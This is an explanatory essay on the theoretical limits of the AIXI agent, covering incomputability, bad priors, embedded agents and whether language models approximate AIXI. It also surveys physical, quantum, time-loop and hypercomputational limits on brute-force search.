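To apply Solomonoff's weighting exactly, a computer would have to solve a form of the halting problem, because it would need to determine which programs will ever produce the right output. As it runs more programs for longer, its estimate of M(*x*) rises towards the true value, but it can never calculate how close the estimate is. Choosing an action is even harder, since two actions may have almost equal values. A program can eventually settle on actions within any chosen margin of the best, but nobody can tell when it has settled.

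The definition leaves out computing time. Hutter illustrates this with a coded message that can be read only by finding the prime factors of a huge number. A simple program can find them, so AIXI would need hardly any data to break the code, but that program is far too slow to be practical on a real computer.

Hutter therefore designed AIXI*tl*, a version that a computer could run in principle. It considers only agent programs of at most *l* bits and gives each one at most *t* steps of computation per action. Each program outputs an action and an estimate of its future reward. A program that overestimated its reward could be chosen over better ones, so AIXI*tl* first searches all proofs up to a certain length and keeps only the programs it can prove never overestimate. In every cycle, it runs the remaining programs and takes the action with the highest estimate.

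The computation for each action grows as *t* × 2^*l*, which doubles with every bit added to *l*. A hundred bits holds about a dozen characters of text, but a machine that could run 10^18 candidate programs of that length a second would need 40,000 years to choose one action. Searching for the proofs takes far longer, because a proof about a program is usually much longer than the program.

Even with enough time, AIXI*tl* is guaranteed to match a program only if there is a short proof that the program never overestimates its expected reward. An excellent program might have no such proof, in which case AIXI*tl* would not use it. The Gödel machine has a similar weakness.

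### The choice of programming language

The length of a program depends on the language it is written in, but this matters little for prediction. A program in one language can run in another through an interpreter, a fixed piece of code that translates between them. If the interpreter is 1,000 bits long, no program needs to grow by more than 1,000 bits, and the limit on total error rises by a fixed amount.

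*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proved that AIXI has no such protection. For any computable policy, even doing nothing, the paper constructs a language with a very short program for a "dogmatic" world. This world behaves normally as long as the agent follows the policy, but gives no reward after a single deviation.

An agent that follows the policy never finds evidence against the dogmatic world, because that world looks exactly like a normal one until the agent disobeys. In one version of the construction, the agent believes in the dogmatic world with 99% probability, so it expects disobeying to earn at most 1% of the maximum reward. It will therefore do nothing forever, unless it expects less from doing nothing.

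In a prediction game that gives a reward of 1 for each correct binary digit, such a dogma could keep AIXI on a policy that predicts only every third digit correctly, which is worse than tossing a coin. Leike and Hutter could choose the language so that AIXI's score on the Legg–Hutter measure came arbitrarily close to the lowest possible, or rig the measure so that doing nothing scored close to the highest.

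These languages are contrived, and the proof does not show that AIXI would misbehave with an ordinary one. But it is hard to state a rule that excludes the bad ones. In the 99% example, a normal program needs to be only seven or eight bits longer in the dogmatic language, so a short interpreter does not show that a language is sensible. Markus Müller had earlier tried to define a "natural" language mathematically, but failed.

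AIXI's underlying problem is that it may explore too little to correct its initial beliefs. Leike and Hutter discuss an agent called BayesExp, which explores more and eventually performs well on average, whichever programming language is used to define its initial beliefs. However, it has to try actions it expects to be very harmful or dangerous. It could also meet this formal standard of performance by falling into a trap where every action is equally bad, since any choice would then be optimal.

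### An agent outside its own world

*Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) compares AIXI to someone playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons but whose mind can't be rewritten by anything in the game. A real AI runs on a computer that is part of the world, so people's actions or its own could damage the hardware or change the program, a possibility AIXI can't represent.

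AIXI considers only computable worlds, but AIXI itself is not computable, so a world that contains AIXI is not among its hypotheses. For the same reason, two AIXIs in the same world couldn't model each other correctly, and the guarantee that their predictions will become accurate no longer applies. Adding the missing agent to the list of hypotheses doesn't solve the problem, because the first agent may behave differently once its list includes the second. The second agent's list must then grow to include the new behaviour, and so on.

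A simple alternative is to have the agent use Solomonoff's method to predict its own actions as well as the environment's responses. Wyeth and Hutter tested this idea, which they call joint AIXI, on an environment where the reward always equals the action, 0 or 1. They proved that if an adversary chooses the actions, the method can fail to learn even this rule. A small correction to the probabilities fixes the problem for environments without randomness. It is unknown whether joint AIXI would ever choose such actions itself, so the failure may not matter in practice.

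In 2015, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute found a more complete solution called a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions about how likely a program is to produce a given output, even if that program uses the same device. A program could try to cause a contradiction by asking whether it will probably output 1 and then doing the opposite. The oracle avoids the contradiction by answering at random, so that the program outputs 1 exactly half the time and neither answer is wrong. With such an oracle, an agent like AIXI can have hypotheses about worlds that contain other agents like itself.

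*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) extended this to an agent that treats itself as part of the world. Each of its hypotheses describes a whole universe that includes the agent, so it predicts its own actions along with everything else. The researchers, most of them at Google, proved that such agents can form consistent predictions about one another without an endless chain of "I predict that you predict that I predict".

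An embedded agent can also learn something about others from its own choices. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each decide whether to cooperate. Each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if neither does, while a player who betrays a cooperator gets 5 and leaves the other with nothing. Betrayal scores higher whatever the other player does, so it is the rational choice in standard game theory. But if the other player is probably a copy of the agent, the agent's own decision is evidence about what the copy will decide. With a 90% chance that both make the same choice, cooperating scores 2.7 on average and betrayal 1.4. Philosophers disagree about whether it is rational to treat one's own choice as evidence about another's, but the agents of Meulemans and colleagues are designed to do so.

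The theory removes the contradiction but not the other obstacles. The agents are still incomputable, and they must all use the same oracle. Dogmatic beliefs may become even harder to escape, because an agent can now take the fact that it is considering something unusual as evidence that it lives in a bad universe. The theory also doesn't yet explain how an agent could safely change its own program, as a self-improving AI would need to.

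### A small version that runs

In 2011 Joel Veness and colleagues published a practical approximation of AIXI called MC-AIXI-CTW. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) explains that it replaces both of AIXI's impossible steps. It uses context tree weighting, which predicts each bit from the bits just before it, instead of considering all programs. This method averages over a huge number of such prediction rules, giving simpler ones more weight. The program also samples possible futures with a tree search similar to AlphaZero's, instead of examining every one.

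The same program learned several small games without being told the rules, including noughts and crosses, a simplified form of poker and a version of *Pac-Man* in which it could see only part of the maze. In *Pac-Man* it learned to find food and run from ghosts, but not to chase the ghosts when it could eat them.

This shows that AIXI's method can work without knowledge of a particular game. But rules based on the most recent bits are a tiny fraction of all programs. They can't easily express a pattern that depends on something far in the past, or on a concept such as an object that moves out of sight. No one has scaled this approach to compete with neural networks, and Genewein and colleagues concede that AIXI's theory has not been a main driver of modern AI.

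### Do language models approximate AIXI?

Genewein and colleagues argue that developers may be approaching AIXI by another route. They start from the link between prediction and compression. A model that gives the next token a probability *p* can store that token in about −log₂ *p* bits, so training a model to lower its loss also trains it to compress text. Solomonoff's method is the theoretical limit of this compression, because it finds any pattern that a program can express.

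A network can also learn to imitate Solomonoff's weighing of hypotheses. If it trains on sequences from many sources, it predicts best by inferring from the start of each sequence which sources could have produced it. With training data from a wide enough range of programs, this could in principle approach Solomonoff's method. The internet contains traces of many processes, from chess games to chemical reactions, so pretraining might be a limited version of such training.

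The remaining part of AIXI is planning. Self-AIXI, an agent proposed in 2023, predicts its own future behaviour and looks only one step ahead for an improvement. As it learns to predict its improved behaviour, the improvements accumulate, and under certain assumptions it ends up acting like AIXI. With a good enough predictor, developers might therefore only have to add some search and planning, as they already do with reasoning models and agents.

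This is a reason to doubt that today's methods face a fundamental barrier, but it is weak evidence that they will reach superintelligence. Genewein and colleagues call their own arguments neither complete nor conclusive. A proof that a method reaches the ideal with unlimited data and computing power does not show how close a system with realistic amounts of both will get. The simplest algorithms that approach AIXI need rapidly increasing computation for each equal gain in intelligence, and nobody has used the theory to show that neural networks scale better.

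The argument also assumes that networks are flexible enough to represent the right programs and that training will find them. A short program may take billions of steps to run, but a network does a fixed amount of computation for each token. Writing out intermediate steps helps with this. Meulemans and colleagues consider it an open problem to train networks that reliably favour simple explanations and anticipate changes they have not seen. AIXI also keeps learning for as long as it runs, unlike most of today's language models.

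The theorem about Self-AIXI requires the agent's true behaviour to be among the possibilities it considers. The known ways to guarantee this use reflective oracles or similar devices that no computer can fully reproduce. Meulemans and colleagues expect any practical approximation to violate the equivalent condition in their theory, but they don't know whether performance would then decline gradually or break down.

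## Quantum computers, time loops and machines beyond Turing's limits

No ordinary computer can run AIXI, but several proposals try to approach that ideal with more computing power instead of better methods. Someone who could test every possible program, proof or design would not need to know how to devise a good one. The proposed machines include quantum computers, which exist, and computers the size of planets, which known physics seems to allow. Others depend on time travel or infinite computation and may be impossible.

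### How much ordinary matter can compute

In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer found that erasing one bit of information must release at least this much energy as heat:

*k* × *T* × ln 2

*T* is the temperature and *k* is Boltzmann's constant, which converts temperature to energy. The erased information has to go somewhere, and it ends up in the random motion of molecules. At room temperature the minimum is about 3 × 10^−21 joules per bit. A data centre that draws a gigawatt to do 10^21 operations a second uses enough energy per operation to erase about 350 million bits at that minimum. If an operation had to erase a thousand bits, chips could still become about 350,000 times more efficient.

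The limit applies only to operations that lose information. A NOT gate, which turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0, loses none, because its input can be worked out from its output. Charles Bennett showed in 1973 that any computation can be done using only reversible steps like this one, though a real machine would still have to erase its errors.

Energy also limits speed. In *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, the physicist Seth Lloyd calculates that a computer with energy *E* can do at most 2*E*/πħ operations a second, where ħ is a constant from quantum physics. A one-kilogram computer has 9 × 10^16 joules if all its mass counts as energy, so it could do at most 5.4 × 10^50 operations a second.

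No machine is likely to get near this figure. The kilogram would have to turn into radiation at more than half a billion degrees. Even if only one operation in ten billion went wrong, removing the errors would take about as much power as the Sun produces. Lloyd's estimate for a kilogram of ordinary atoms is 10^40 operations a second. At that rate, a machine could still do all the computation Cotra estimates for animal evolution in under three hours, even if each of her operations took a thousand of Lloyd's.

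Larger designs also stay within known physics. *The Physics of Information Processing Superobjects* (Sandberg, 1999) sketched a diamond sphere 18,000 kilometres across that could do up to 10^49 operations a second. A much larger solid sphere would collapse under its own gravity. At the proposed temperature of 4 degrees above absolute zero, the sphere could give off so little heat that fewer than one operation in 10^16 could erase a bit.

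His other design is a Dyson sphere, which surrounds a star with solar collectors and computers. It could do 10^51 operations a second, though a message between distant parts would take about 11 minutes. *Dyson Spheres* (2020) gives a figure of about 10^47. Sandberg's is higher because most of the operations in his design don't erase information.

In 1999 Robert Bradbury proposed nesting several Dyson spheres around one star, where the outer shells would run on waste heat from the inner ones. *Matrioshka Brain* (Eddison, Marsden and colleagues, 2017) describes this design. However, *Application of the Thermodynamics of Radiation to Dyson Spheres as Work Extractors* (2023) finds little or no advantage in the extra shells.

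### Why trying everything fails

The table shows the longest programs that each machine could try exhaustively in a year, if testing a program took only one operation.

| Computer | Operations per second | Program length |
|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 data centre | 10^21 | 94 bits |
| One kilogram of ordinary atoms | 10^40 | 157 bits |
| Sandberg's diamond sphere | 10^49 | 187 bits |
| Lloyd's limit for one kilogram | 5.4 × 10^50 | 193 bits |
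| Sandberg's star-powered computer | 10^51 | 194 bits |

Each extra bit doubles the number of programs, so the star-powered computer gets only 100 bits further than a data centre that already exists.

A 500-bit program is about as long as 60 characters of text, and there are 2^500, or about 3 × 10^150, such programs. In *Computational capacity of the universe*, Lloyd estimates that the observable universe can have performed at most 10^120 operations since the Big Bang. Trying every 500-bit program would take at least 3 × 10^30 times that many operations. More time would not help much, because *Universal Limits on Computation* finds that any computer's total future capacity is also finite if the expansion of the universe keeps accelerating.

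Developers can train a language model without trying every combination of weights, because they can use the loss to work out which way to adjust each one. Brute force is for problems where a wrong answer gives no information about where the right one is.

### What quantum computers add

A quantum bit, or qubit, can be in a combination of 0 and 1. Describing *n* qubits takes 2^*n* numbers, called amplitudes, one for each string of 0s and 1s. Measuring the qubits gives only one string, so it is misleading to say, as popular accounts often do, that a quantum computer tries every answer at once. The probability of getting a particular string is the square of its amplitude's size, so if every string has the same amplitude, the result is a random guess. Amplitudes can also be negative, so a useful quantum algorithm makes the amplitudes of wrong answers cancel.

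In 1996 Lov Grover found a quantum algorithm that speeds up any search in which a program can recognise the right answer. With *N* candidates, the right one starts with an amplitude of 1/√*N*, and each early step raises this by about 2/√*N*. After roughly 0.79 × √*N* steps, the computer almost certainly outputs the right answer. For a million candidates, that is about 785 steps instead of an average of half a million guesses. Other researchers have proved that no quantum algorithm that can only test candidates can do fundamentally better.

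Searching all 500-bit programs with Grover's algorithm would take about 10^75 steps. Even at Lloyd's limit, a one-kilogram quantum computer would need millions of times the age of the universe to finish. The algorithm roughly doubles the length of the programs a computer can search in a given number of steps, but even this large gain doesn't make brute force a route to superintelligence.

In practice the gain is smaller, because quantum computers need a lot of error correction, which slows each step. If a quantum step took a million times as long as an ordinary one, Grover's search would be faster only with more than about 2.5 trillion candidates. The algorithm also gains little from extra machines. A hundred quantum computers running it are only ten times as fast as one, whereas a hundred ordinary computers can search a list a hundred times as fast as one.

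Some problems allow much larger gains. Peter Shor's 1994 algorithm finds the factors of large numbers exponentially faster than any known ordinary method. It works because factoring contains a hidden repeating pattern, and a quantum computer can find how often the pattern repeats.

### Quantum speed-ups on typical inputs

In 2009 Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis stated a conjecture implying that some kinds of exponential speed-up need such a pattern. The start-up Physical Superintelligence (PSI) announced in November 2026 that an AI had proved it. According to PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026), the company's research system, running an unreleased Anthropic model, had a complete proof on the third day of its run.

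The result concerns how many times a computer has to look at its input, a long string of 0s and 1s. An ordinary look reads one bit, while a quantum look can spread over many positions. After *T* quantum looks, the probability that the computer answers "yes" is a polynomial in the input bits, a sum of terms that each multiply at most 2*T* of them. PSI gives a small example:

0.1 + 0.5*x*₄ + 0.2*x*₁*x*₂ + 0.1*x*₃

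Each *x* is 0 or 1. Reading only *x*₄ narrows the result to either between 0.1 and 0.4 or between 0.6 and 0.9. Under the theorem, every polynomial of this kind has at least one fairly influential bit, unless its value hardly varies. An ordinary computer can read that bit, work out the polynomial that remains, and repeat until the unread bits barely matter. For most inputs, it can predict the quantum computer's answer this way, and the number of bits it reads grows no faster than a fixed power of *T*.

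A quantum computer therefore can't answer yes-or-no questions about typical random strings with exponentially fewer looks than a classical computer needs. In *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, Aaronson (2026) stresses that this leaves much of quantum computing's advantage intact. Shor's algorithm relies on a pattern that random strings almost never have, and simulations of physics and chemistry generally don't involve this kind of input. Quantum computers can also achieve exponential gains on random inputs when the task is to find a solution instead of answering yes or no.

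Text and medical records are not random strings, so the theorem doesn't rule out large quantum gains in learning from them. But someone would have to find structure in such data that a quantum computer can exploit and an ordinary neural network can't.

### Quantum machine learning

Hopes for exponentially faster machine learning grew after 2009, when Aram Harrow, Avinatan Hassidim and Seth Lloyd published a quantum algorithm for solving large systems of linear equations, which are common in machine learning. Under favourable conditions, doubling the number of equations adds only a fixed amount to the running time.

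One of the favourable conditions is that the data is already in the quantum computer. Forty qubits have about a trillion amplitudes, which can represent a trillion numbers. But loading a trillion arbitrary numbers from an ordinary disk takes about a trillion steps, which cancels the exponential gain. At a million steps a second, loading would take more than 11 days, and the computer would have to repeat it after each measurement. Engineers have proposed a quantum memory that would supply the numbers much faster, but nobody has built a large one. Reading out a long list of answers is similarly slow, because each measurement reveals so little.

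Some apparent gains came from comparing quantum algorithms with weak ordinary ones. One quantum algorithm for recommending products seemed exponentially faster than any ordinary one until 2018, when the student Ewin Tang found an ordinary algorithm that is only polynomially slower, given similarly convenient access to the data.

Another approach is to train a quantum circuit by adjusting its settings, much as developers train a neural network. In many such circuits, the effect of each adjustment on the circuit's score shrinks exponentially as the number of qubits grows. If the effect halved with every added qubit, it would be about 10^15 times weaker in a 50-qubit circuit, making it very hard to tell which adjustments improve the score.

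Quantum computers are more promising when the data comes from a quantum experiment, because it doesn't have to be loaded from a disk. In 2022 Hsin-Yuan Huang and colleagues used up to 40 qubits to show that a quantum computer can learn some properties of quantum systems from exponentially fewer experiments than conventional methods need. Quantum computers may therefore help an advanced AI with chemistry and materials science. Nobody has used one to train a competitive language model, and no known algorithm is expected to give an exponential gain in that training.

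### Computers that use a time loop

Some solutions to the equations of general relativity contain closed timelike curves, which are paths through spacetime that return to their own past. Kurt Gödel found one such solution in 1949, which describes a rotating universe. Nobody has evidence that these curves exist, so computers that use them are a thought experiment.

*Closed Timelike Curves Make Quantum and Classical Computing Equivalent* (Aaronson and Watrous, 2008) gives two reasons why the most obvious way to compute with a time loop fails, which is to run a long computation and send the answer back to before it began. Someone who received the answer could change the question, which would create a paradox. A computation that takes 10^1000 years is also no more feasible if its answer arrives early, because the computer still has to run for all that time.

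Hans Moravec's *Time Travel and Computing* (1991) had proposed a cleverer design and applied it to the travelling salesman problem, which is to find the shortest round trip through a set of cities. Twenty cities allow about 6 × 10^16 different trips. Moravec's machine takes one trip as input. If the trip is shorter than a chosen limit, the machine outputs it unchanged. Otherwise, it outputs the next trip on a list. A time loop then sends the output back to become the input.

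A trip that is too long can't be the input, because the machine would send back a different one. If a short enough trip exists, the only consistent history is one in which it was the input from the start, so the machine checks one trip without having to search. Moravec thought time loops could also find the best circuit designs and the fastest programs, which would help the machine's owner build better machines.

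A loop containing only a NOT gate seems to have no consistent history, because 0 becomes 1 and 1 becomes 0. In 1991 the physicist David Deutsch proposed that only the probabilities have to be consistent. If the bit is 0 half the time and 1 half the time, flipping it leaves those probabilities unchanged. Any loop with a finite number of states has at least one consistent set of probabilities.

Aaronson and Watrous studied time-loop computers that do only a modest amount of computation on each trip around the loop. They proved that, under Deutsch's rule, such a computer could quickly solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve with polynomial memory, meaning memory that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. The ordinary computer may take exponentially long to solve them. One such problem is determining whether White can force a win at Go within *n*² moves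 on an *n* × *n* board.

The proof has the loop carry one state of a long computation and an extra bit for the answer. Each trip performs a single step. When the computation finishes, the machine sets the bit to 1 for "yes" or 0 for "no" and returns to the first state. Suppose the computation has three states and the answer is "yes". Starting with the wrong bit, the machine would go through

(1, 0) → (2, 0) → (3, 0) → (1, 1) → (2, 1) → (3, 1) → (1, 1) → …

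The states with the wrong bit never recur, so they cannot be part of a consistent history. The only consistent probabilities are one third for each of the three states with the bit at 1, so the bit always gives the right answer. The same method works for a computation of 10^30 steps, although the machine performs only one of them.

An ordinary computer could imitate a computer with a time loop by following the loop from any state until it was sure to have reached the repeating part. This might take exponentially long, but the memory needed would grow only polynomially with the size of the problem. A computer with a time loop therefore can't solve anything that an ordinary computer couldn't solve with polynomial memory. The same limit applies to quantum computers, which would lose any advantage over ordinary ones if both had time loops.

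An arbitrarily small error can change which history is consistent, but Aaronson and Watrous show that error correction could protect their design. The physics is a much greater obstacle. One wormhole design that Moravec describes needs metal plates with the same area as the Earth's orbit, held an atom's width apart. Stephen Hawking conjectured that the laws of physics always prevent time loops from forming, and testing this properly would require a theory of quantum gravity.

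### Oracle machines

A time loop of fixed size can't solve the halting problem, which no ordinary program can solve in every case. Moravec ran into a similar limit with Fermat's Last Theorem, which was still unproved in 1991. His machine could look for a counterexample among the numbers that fit in its circuits, but finding none would leave larger numbers unchecked. A loop of unlimited size could solve the halting problem, according to *Computability Theory of Closed Timelike Curves* (2016).

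In his doctoral work, published in 1939, Turing described a machine that can consult an "oracle", which answers questions no program can answer. He did not explain how the oracle would work, except to say that it could not be a machine.

An oracle for the halting problem could settle any conjecture that a single counterexample would refute. To test Goldbach's conjecture that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, for example, a programmer could write a program that checks the even numbers in turn and stops at the first exception, then use the oracle to determine whether the program ever stops. A computer with the same oracle could also find actions for AIXI that are within any chosen margin of the best. But it could not determine, for every program that uses the oracle, whether that program will stop, because the proof that the halting problem is unsolvable also applies to those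 programs.

Researchers have proposed several ways to build a machine that exceeds Turing's limits, a subject known as hypercomputation. One is to make each step take half as long as the one before. If the first takes a second, infinitely many steps take only two seconds. But faster steps need more energy, and after about 144 halvings a step would be shorter than the Planck time, about 5 × 10^−44 seconds, below which known physics stops working. Another is to store infinitely many answers in the digits of one physical quantity, such as a voltage. Physics appears to allow only a finite amount of information in a finite space with finite energy, so the later digits would not exist.

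The most developed proposals use general relativity. A computer orbits a rotating black hole and runs a program with no time limit, while an observer falls in. In the simplest mathematical description of such a black hole, the observer crosses an inner boundary after a finite time by their own clock, and by then signals from the outside world's entire infinite future can have reached them. If the program ever stops, the computer sends a message. An observer who receives nothing before the crossing therefore knows that the program never stops.

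The computer would need unlimited memory and energy, and it could never break down. Physicists also think black holes eventually evaporate. Even if this one didn't, light falling in would gain more and more energy as the observer approached the inner boundary, and most physicists expect this to destroy both the boundary and the observer. Anyone who got the answer could not bring it out of the black hole.

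It would also be hard to check whether a supposed oracle worked. Someone could in principle confirm an answer that a program stops by running the program. But no finite amount of waiting could confirm an answer that a program runs forever, and many such answers would have no proof.

### Problems that more computation would solve

These machines are useful for working out which tasks require intelligence only because computation is limited. Chess is one, since a computer that could search every possible game would play perfectly without any judgement. Finding a mathematical proof of limited length is another, because a program could check every candidate.

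The size of the shortage depends on how well ordinary algorithms can do. Most researchers believe that no fast algorithm exists for the travelling salesman problem and similar problems, but nobody has proved it. Genewein and colleagues cite AI-produced candidate refutations of the exponential time hypothesis, a conjecture about how quickly the time needed to solve such problems must grow with their size. If one is correct, ordinary computers can solve some of these problems faster than most researchers expected, though not necessarily fast enough to make them easy.

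Other tasks would stay difficult even with a time loop. Moravec suggested that a computer with one might write poetry by finding the best sequence of words to express an idea. But the machine has to recognise a good answer, and nobody has written a program that reliably recognises a great poem. In a search for new medicines, the machine could consider every molecule up to a certain size, but it would need an accurate model of what each one does in the body. If biologists don't know enough to write that model, they have to do more experiments.
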